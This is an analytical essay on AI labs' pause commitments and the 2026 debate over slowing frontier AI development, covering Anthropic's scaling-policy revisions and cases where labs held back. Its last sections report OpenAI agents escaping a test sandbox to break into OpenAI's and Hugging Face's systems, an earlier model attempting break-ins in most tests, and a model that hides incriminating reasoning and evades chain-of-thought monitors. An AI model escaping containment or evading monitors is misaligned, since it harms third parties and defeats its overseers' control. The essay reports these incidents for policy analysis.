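On 2 April, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic added that the appendix on competitors does not prevent it from pausing in other cases, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic said it had always been free to do this and was only clarifying the point. The addition does not oblige Anthropic to pause, but it corrects the impression that the company had ruled out pausing alone. In November, the company delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier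 model to address security* (2026).

The second change is to the automated research threshold, which Anthropic revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4. This threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when the two promises to delay and the duty to seek outside review apply.

Under Version 3.1, Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubled the rate of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the new rate to be double the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed significantly.

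Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year. Without help from AI, growth would now slow to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Two years of threefold growth multiply compute by nine, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, and the model passes the doubling test in version 3.1. To pass in version 3.4, it would also need to double the earlier ninefold rate, which means 81-fold growth in a year. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could do so.

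Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that steady progress might continue. That is a reasonable aim, and version 3.4's use of a historical rate brings it closer to version 3.0. But the edit also means AI could be doing much of the work of AI research without triggering Anthropic's promises to delay, as long as overall progress did not speed up enough.

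Version 3.2, from 29 April, strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report even when the policy does not require one, although the review may be private. The trust must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes give people outside the company's management a way to challenge its judgement, but they do not oblige Anthropic to pause.

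Version 3.3, from 26 May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists for a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one. The new definition is broader in that it covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, while the old one required far more damage. But it is also stricter, because the model must be able to replace a leading specialist, whereas previously significant help was enough. The change has little direct effect on restraint, because Anthropic does not promise to pause at this threshold.

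The other changes in version 3.4 are mostly administrative. A Risk Report may now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, Anthropic must disclose where it has removed information, and several reviewers can share the work of an outside review. One change could weaken internal scrutiny, because Anthropic now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic said it needed to protect very sensitive information as the company grows. The remaining staff still receive a lightly edited version.

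### What became weaker and what became stronger

Two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, reviewed version 3.0 within weeks of its release. Williams and Freund's review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, gives their own views, not GovAI's. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first, but became more positive after studying it closely.

They found the loss of the pause commitment the most worrying change, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. Anthropic would not face the same consequences if it acknowledged high risk in a Risk Report and justified the release there. A real pause could also have been a credible warning to others.

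They identified several other losses. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic no longer has to write a case showing that it has reduced the risk from models that can do an entry-level researcher's work. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and dropped references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

However, Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any better ones elsewhere if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund particularly valued the Risk Reports, because a model can be dangerous before its release and no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed. They also thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge Anthropic's progress than the old promise of ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had never clearly defined.

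They reached their overall judgement by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to claim its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

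The strength of this argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, so for them the rewrite gave up little. The loss would seem larger to someone who thought the old promise had even a modest chance of working, or that it was pushing staff to finish safeguards they would otherwise neglect. The gains are also uncertain, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

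Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic had done less than its own reasoning implied it should. They worried that other developers would weaken their own promises without adopting reports like Anthropic's new ones.

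### What three versions require when safeguards are not ready

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The comparison below shows how much of that promise remained by July 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
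|---|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready | Stop training | Use interim measures that protect equally well, and train no model of equal or greater ability until security is ready | No general duty to stop; delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are careful |
| Release safeguards are not ready | Delay release | Delay release or use equally protective interim measures | Same as for security; keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |
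| A rival is careless | Hold back, except in an extreme emergency | May lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay if that rival has a highly capable model or soon will |
| Rivals' safeguards are unknown | Hold back | Hold back | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| What Anthropic must publish if it goes ahead | A public case for using the emergency exception, as far as possible | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, if it lowers safeguards because of a rival | A Risk Report that explains why the benefits justify the risks |

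Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but there is no longer a clear consequence if it fails to. Williams and Freund noted that the new policy leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet one of these remaining commitments.

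## 2025 to 2026: The argument over whether one developer should hold back

After Anthropic dropped its promise, people argued over two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a developer should pause alone if it can't make its next model safe, and whether it should promise in advance to do so. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he opposes promising one.

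### The case against pausing alone

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan's remark is a conclusion. The reasoning behind it, pieced together from what Anthropic, Karnofsky and others have written, runs roughly as follows:

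1. If one developer pauses, its rivals will continue.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the developer that pauses.
3. A developer needs a place at or near the frontier to do useful safety research and to influence rules and industry norms.
4. A lone pause therefore barely lowers the total risk, or even raises it.

The conclusion combines a weak claim, that a pause would barely lower the risk, with a strong one, that a pause would raise it. The weak claim holds if close rivals continue and the danger depends mainly on the most advanced model. To support the strong claim, a company also needs to show that its rivals are less careful, or that the world would lose safety research or influence that nobody else would supply. Anthropic relied on the strong claim in February 2026, so it needs to show more than that it has competitors.

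### Whether rivals would continue

There is plenty of evidence that rivals would want to continue. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition, says that both companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on investors' story about AI, so a company that stopped would disappoint many investors. The economist Christian Catalini responded to the petition by asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

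This is evidence about pressure, though, and doesn't show how rivals behaved when a competitor paused. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. So a frontier developer will sometimes stop without waiting for the others. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, so its pause is weak evidence of whether it would stop because Anthropic or Google had.

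China's intentions are also less clear than people usually assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A rival can still overtake a company that has paused, even without racing, but a slower rival takes longer to catch up, so the leader can pause for longer before losing its lead.

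Some people object that the leader's own progress helps its rivals keep advancing. A successful model draws investors into the field and shows competitors what is possible, as ChatGPT did. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself, so catching up is easier than making the advance first. If the leader stops, its rivals eventually have no better model to copy.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and pauses for a year, while its closest rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after six months and then advances the frontier for another six, so the pause delays the frontier by six months. If the rival moves a third more slowly once it has nobody to copy, it makes only four months' progress in the second half of the year, and the delay is eight months. The numbers are invented, but in both cases six months of the delay come from the lead alone. A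 pause by a company with a real lead therefore delays the frontier even if every rival continues, though a lead of two weeks would provide almost no delay.

Karnofsky expected a pause in early 2026 to help rivals raise money, which would work against the slowdown from having no leader to copy. Both effects are plausible, but new funding could speed rivals up within months, while the lack of a leader would matter only after they had caught up.

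### Whether rivals are less careful

Any developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, and all of them have a reason to believe it. Suppose three companies differ in how careful they are, and the other two take the place of whichever one pauses. The most careful company would be right to argue that its replacements are less careful, but the least careful company could make the same argument and would be wrong.

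The argument may still sometimes be right, because some company is the most careful and its absence could make things worse. But a company's opinion of itself is very weak evidence that it is the most careful. Outside comparisons, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, are better evidence, although outsiders see only part of what happens inside a lab.

A careful company can also stop being careful. One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that a developer that moves as fast as a reckless rival can no longer reasonably be called careful. That overstates the point, because two companies can move equally fast and still protect their models differently. Anthropic, for example, kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise to pause. Still, having the careful company in front helps only to the extent that it remains more careful than its rivals after matching their speed.

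Kaplan said Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve". He expected Anthropic to do much better than its worst rival, but a model can be built more carefully than any competitor's and still be too dangerous.

In September 2026 Axios quoted a related warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, slowing frontier development matters more than which lab leads it, and a pause by one lab is less useful if it only changes which lab is ahead.

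### Whether safety work needs a place at the frontier

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for working at the frontier in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. To learn how to align very capable systems, researchers need to study them, because results from weaker systems may not carry over. Capable AI can also do some of the research, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind include this in their safety plans.

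Their first objection is that racing leaves researchers less time to learn from each model. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long. A company that pauses can go on studying its current model, and that research becomes less relevant only as rivals move well beyond the model. The need for frontier systems is therefore a good argument against pausing for years, but a much weaker one against pausing for three months.

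Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built. The developer uses testing to learn when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. At that point it needs what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to stop. They argue that without this ability, a developer gains little from knowing that the next step is unsafe.

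This is awkward for a company that stays at the frontier partly to find out when AI becomes dangerous. If it won't stop when it finds out, much of its research loses its purpose. The findings might still persuade a government to act or help another lab build better safeguards, but then the value of the research depends on someone else being willing to stop.

Karnofsky gave a separate reason for wanting influence. He argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that rivals who think they are winning have less reason to accept a government-backed slowdown. He had also noticed that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do.

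Critics asked what Anthropic had done with its influence. I.M.J. McInnis, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, wanted Amodei to say openly that a pause was possible and desirable, since political will depends partly on what the heads of AI companies tell the public. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's leaders had seldom described the whole situation in public. That criticism was fairer in April 2026 than by the autumn. In September the four largest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The episode supports the view that being at the frontier gets a company heard. It also means that protecting its influence is no longer a reason for a company to stay silent about wanting to slow down.

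### A pause as a warning

A company that says its technology could kill millions of people, and then releases the next version on schedule, gives governments a reason to doubt it. Pausing would be harder to dismiss as marketing, because it would cost the company money. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic stop developing more capable models for three months and put all its resources into safety. Anthropic would let outsiders verify the pause, state publicly that there is now a significant risk of creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask the other labs to join.

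The post calls this scenario highly speculative but predicts that it would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One reason is that Altman and Hassabis had both suggested they would stop if others did, and a real pause would test those statements.

Karnofsky thought such a warning would have backfired in early 2026 because Anthropic would have looked alarmist. He had a point about timing, since the company could not show strong evidence at the time that its models were dangerous. But the political climate changed considerably within months, and an argument about how officials would react in February is a poor guide to how they would react after an accident like OpenAI's.

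Karnofsky's remark about offering a draw strengthens the case for a pause by a company that is ahead. A struggling company gives up little by stopping, and rivals may assume it needed to stop anyway. The leader gives up the most, so its pause is the most convincing, but it also has the strongest reason to continue.

### Acts that may be wrong whatever others do

Some people think that creating a serious risk of human extinction is wrong in itself, even if someone else would otherwise create it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, noted an argument of this kind from virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. Mowshowitz called that argument reasonably strong.

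The earlier example of five firms that each release an unguarded model shows the appeal of this view. If each firm judges only its own effect, none has done anything wrong, yet together they have made a catastrophe possible. A duty not to take part in creating such a danger would apply to all five.

One difficulty with this view is that airlines and drug companies also impose some risk on people who never agreed to it, so the duty needs a threshold. Another is that if a company were right that its pause would raise the total risk, it would have to choose between following the duty and making the world safer. People have long disagreed about such choices. But the numbered argument can't settle the matter, because it is only about what rivals would do, and the objection is that rivals' conduct doesn't excuse the company's. Karnofsky accepted that a lone pause might be right on grounds other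 than its consequences.

### *Against racing to AGI* and the trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote mainly about countries, particularly whether the United States should race China to build AGI. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and would provide a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They also believe that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept these assumptions at first and argue that racing would still be a mistake.

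It does this by changing one payoff at a time in a table for two players:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back (each) | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks further | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

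The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper lists five separate dangers to justify the second row: AI that seizes power, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. Several of the others need political agreements, laws or changes in institutions, which take more time than a race allows. Racing could also make nuclear war more likely, for instance if a country feared that AI was about to reveal where its submarines were.

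The third row reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. AGI might bring domination only to a country that is far ahead, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model, copying it or attacking the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control.

The last row is an assurance game, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman classified it the same way in a 2024 paper, where they called a race to superintelligence self-defeating. Both pairs' main argument is that if racing endangers even the winner, every country has a selfish reason to avoid it.

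The third row supports this conclusion less than the paper suggests. Racing alone and joint restraint now have the same payoff, which the paper takes to mean that racing no longer dominates. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a nervous player would race. The conclusion depends mostly on the last step, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that countries could agree on rules, check compliance and punish cheating. The paper does not estimate how likely they are to manage that. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this step, because a slightly lower value for racing alone would have produced a trust dilemma without it.

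The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference, and the paper warns against reading more into them. Taken literally, the numbers in the last row would mean that a player should hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing so was above one in three.

Holding back alone scores 0 in every row, so in these tables it is never the better choice against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races convinces its rivals that they have to race too. They acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. If extinction is bad enough, holding back is better even against a rival that is certain to race, as in the two-lab example when L was 700.

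The argument applies to companies only in part. A government can negotiate treaties and impose sanctions to change its rival's choice, whereas a company can mostly just set an example and speak publicly. The paper also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little and talent still moved between labs and countries. By 2026, frontier companies, at least, were competing. The warning that racing creates the rival one fears still fits companies well, perhaps better than it fits countries, because companies see each other's launches within hours.

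### The best case for staying ahead

People who favour staying ahead can accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still see no basis for trusting their rivals. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary commitments had been "a nice idea in 2024", when they might have grown into an international agreement. He no longer thought that plausible, and concluded that "in the strategic landscape of 2026, racing is the right move", both for profit and for the people alive today. Mowshowitz quotes this and a reply from Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who agreed with the first part and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like.

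The most persuasive version of this argument is that a company should save its lead for later. A company that is six months ahead can use those months only once. If the most dangerous systems are still to come, pausing when they arrive may do more good, especially if AI can then do much of the safety research. Pausing too early uses up the lead on a smaller danger and leaves another developer ahead when the larger one arrives. A leading company is also in a stronger position to propose joint restraint, as Karnofsky suggested.

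Amodei has made a similar argument about countries. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, so that American companies are far enough ahead to slow down among themselves.

This is a serious argument for delaying a pause, but it works only if the company eventually pauses. Nobody can be sure when the most dangerous stage has arrived, and continuing will probably be more commercially valuable then than it is now. The journalist Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that a company that believes the race goes better if it takes part will never find a moment to drop out. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, which partly answers Lovely's objection, to the extent that Anthropic can be trusted to keep its promises.

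### Whether to promise a pause in advance

A company will find it hardest to stop when rivals are close and a valuable model is nearly ready. This is the main reason to promise beforehand. Breaking a public promise is embarrassing and expensive, so a company that has made one is more likely to do what it once thought right.

One of Karnofsky's readers compared this to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike may help nobody, but a firm intention to retaliate can prevent the strike. Perhaps a credible promise to pause could likewise have prevented the race, even if keeping it during a race would look foolish. The comparison fails because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a lone pause helps the rival that keeps going, so a promise to pause can't deter anyone. It can still reassure rivals who would rather hold back, if such rivals exist and believe it.

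A promise can also benefit the company that makes it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, suggested that Anthropic and its staff had used the old commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. He thought it was plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but he could not confirm it.

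Thomas answered him point by point, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thought it likely that people had sometimes used the policy against critics, and agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation. He said the aim had been to show governments that such commitments worked, and if they turned out to work badly, at least nobody had written them into law. He would not discuss fundraising, except to point out that the company's first major round came well before the policy.

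Karnofsky argues against binding promises because he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He thinks companies will abandon measures that hurt the business a lot but reduce risk only a little, and a rigid promise made years ahead can easily turn out to be such a measure. He also points out that METR's original description of scaling policies let a developer continue, with a public warning, if less careful rivals rushed ahead.

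That is a fair account of METR's idea, but Anthropic's first policy was much stricter. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, and a reader in 2023 had no reason to assume that ordinary competition would justify one. Another difficulty, noted by Mowshowitz, is that if policymakers mostly require what companies already do, as Karnofsky observed, companies that commit to less give policymakers less to require.

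### What breaking the promise cost

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Anthropic should never have published its old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable" given the company's aims. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. These positions are compatible, because someone who promises too much may be right to back out, but if backing out has no consequences, nobody has a reason to believe the next promise.

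Habryka would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. But he did not want the policy to be its reason for doing so, because Anthropic would then look like a company that had accidentally taken itself out of the race and wanted to hold the others back.

People also disagreed about how firm the promise had been. The policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it. But Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He also cited an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy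 stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

Hubinger's distinction is correct as a matter of wording, but knowing where the line is today doesn't help a listener much in judging whether a company will stop. Thomas, who counts himself among the employees who acted poorly, conceded that much of the original text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". His admission is stronger evidence than complaints from people who never trusted the old policy, because he works at the company and likes the new one.

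Thomas also said that many employees could read preliminary discussions of something like version 3 as early as January 2025. The public promise therefore stood for about a year while staff considered replacing it.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. But he thought the damage would spread beyond the company, making it harder for labs and governments to trust one another when they tried to coordinate. He now reads Anthropic's policies as statements of intent, and Habryka objected when Thomas again described the company as "committed" to something. Both would presumably read version 3's promises to delay the same way. Mowshowitz said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

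For some people this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust the company.

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay objected that critics were punishing Anthropic more severely for breaking a promise than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had hardly taken safety seriously at all. If that continues, companies will learn to promise nothing. To prevent this, critics would have to be at least as hard on companies that never made a promise as on those that broke one. Forgiving broken promises wouldn't work, because the penalty for breaking them is what gave them value.

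### A promise to stop if the others do

A developer can make a conditional commitment to stop if every other major developer does, a middle option between an unconditional promise and no promise. A company that sincerely prefers joint restraint to a race risks little by making this commitment, because it takes effect only if the others stop, and the company then loses no ground by stopping too. Even when the two-lab example is a prisoner's dilemma, both labs gain if the commitment is triggered.

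The promise places some burdens on a company, which may have debts to pay during the pause and has to let inspectors check that it has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would also be tempted to cheat, since racing while the others pause would give it the best outcome. But refusing to make the promise suggests that the company would rather race than have everybody stop, or that it doesn't believe anyone could verify the condition.

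Protesters began asking for this promise in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to. Dazed reported that his open letter specified companies in both the West and China.

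At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reprints part of a newsletter by Robert Wright, he added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

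At another session in Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within a year or two, said he wished they had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

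At the end of the session, either Hassabis or Amodei said of a longer timeline, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript attributes the words to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes them to Amodei. Both men had expressed the same wish earlier in the session, so it matters little which of them said this.

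Transformer concluded that the two executives were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements fit an assurance game at least as well, since each said he would like to slow down if the others did, and neither said he would rather race while the others waited. But statements alone can't settle which game it is, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause enforced on everyone. The difference would appear only if one of them could cheat without getting caught.

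Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, wanted firmer answers. Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected about 140 people to march past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, after Anthropic dropped its promise. For a march in July he expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and the condition now explicitly included China. He argued that a chief executive who says what he expects to do has not committed to doing it. That is a reasonable complaint about Hassabis's "I think so", which was about what he would advocate. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work something out is even vaguer.

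One critic of the hunger strikes thought the companies were very unlikely to stop together unless the US government told them to, so the protesters should instead ask chief executives to call for a government order. A promise to stop once the others have stopped also has a logical gap, since every company could keep it without any of them stopping. The companies would need a shared date for stopping, or someone to announce that the condition has been met.

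Even so, matching promises would show each company that the others claim to prefer restraint, and would make it embarrassing to refuse if a government proposed a date. Karnofsky said he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he didn't want the company to bind itself to a pause if an industry-wide one looked unrealistic.

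After Amodei and Altman called for government to help pace frontier AI development, the protesters eventually turned to government too. Trazzi organised a march asking San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. In December 2026 Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). His condition is now close to the one the marchers set in July, with verification added, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping.

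## April to October 2026: Developers that held back on their own

While executives discussed whether they would stop if everyone else did, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI each held something back with no assurance that anyone would join them. Moonshot AI is a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. A model's ability to hack computer systems played a part in each case.

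Two of the cases concern reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Environments are the tasks together with the simulated computer systems in which the model attempts them.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a successor | The model's hacking ability |
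| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | A break-in by its own agents, and the hacking ability of a new model |
| Anthropic, summer | RL in higher-risk environments on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| Moonshot, October | Hacking material, which it left out of training | Permanently, for that model | Hacking ability that grew with training |

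### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, the company had already used the model to find thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have looked for flaws to exploit. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

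In a passage that Willison quoted, the company said it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale, but first needed better safeguards, which it would test on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

As with GPT-2 in 2019, the extra time depended on how quickly others caught up. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 now matched Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic's chosen partners therefore had less than five weeks before a rival company had an equally capable model. After that, Anthropic could delay public access only to its own model.

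Anthropic also kept developing stronger models. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to mythos.one. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic gave partners Mythos 5 without them. Withholding Mythos Preview thus gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build safeguards, but it did not slow the development of more capable models.

DataNorth reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value. The sales it gave up by keeping its best model off the market are harder to estimate.

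The episode also got the government's attention. Axios described Mythos as the first model to cause panic, and reported that the White House, which had opposed AI regulation when it took office, was now considering reviews of new models before release. This gives some support to the idea that restraint can serve as a warning. But the model's ability to find security flaws would have alarmed officials anyway, so it is unclear how much the decision to withhold it contributed.

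### OpenAI pauses some training

In July, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and called the incident a "warning shot". An internal team had noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how serious those signs were.

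OpenAI held back different kinds of work for different periods:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.
- It paused RL on its latest models meant for release for two weeks.
- It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.
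- From 7 August, it paused any internal work on its upcoming model Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Work on products for customers continued. After the two-week pause, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training under stricter controls, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The company gave slightly different accounts of the cause. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In its own statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named both the incident and the evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Two weeks later, it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and had given it time to harden its training systems. The simplest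 reading is that the incident started the pause and the evidence about Astra made the company more cautious about ending it.

During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems, tested its defences, and extended its automated monitoring. If a monitor now detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI later estimated that in July this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate suggests that OpenAI used the pause to address a real weakness.

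OpenAI also spent some of the pause on alignment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in a test based on the July incident, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. The pause can't fully explain this improvement, because OpenAI attributed Astra's alignment to several long-running projects.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, reports a less reassuring result. The new monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI asked it to. So a few weeks were enough to extend the monitoring to more work, but not to ensure it would stay reliable as models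 improved.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts told *Fortune* that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The monitoring is a continuing expense and uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Neither figure includes the cost of releasing Astra later than planned.

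### Anthropic pauses some training

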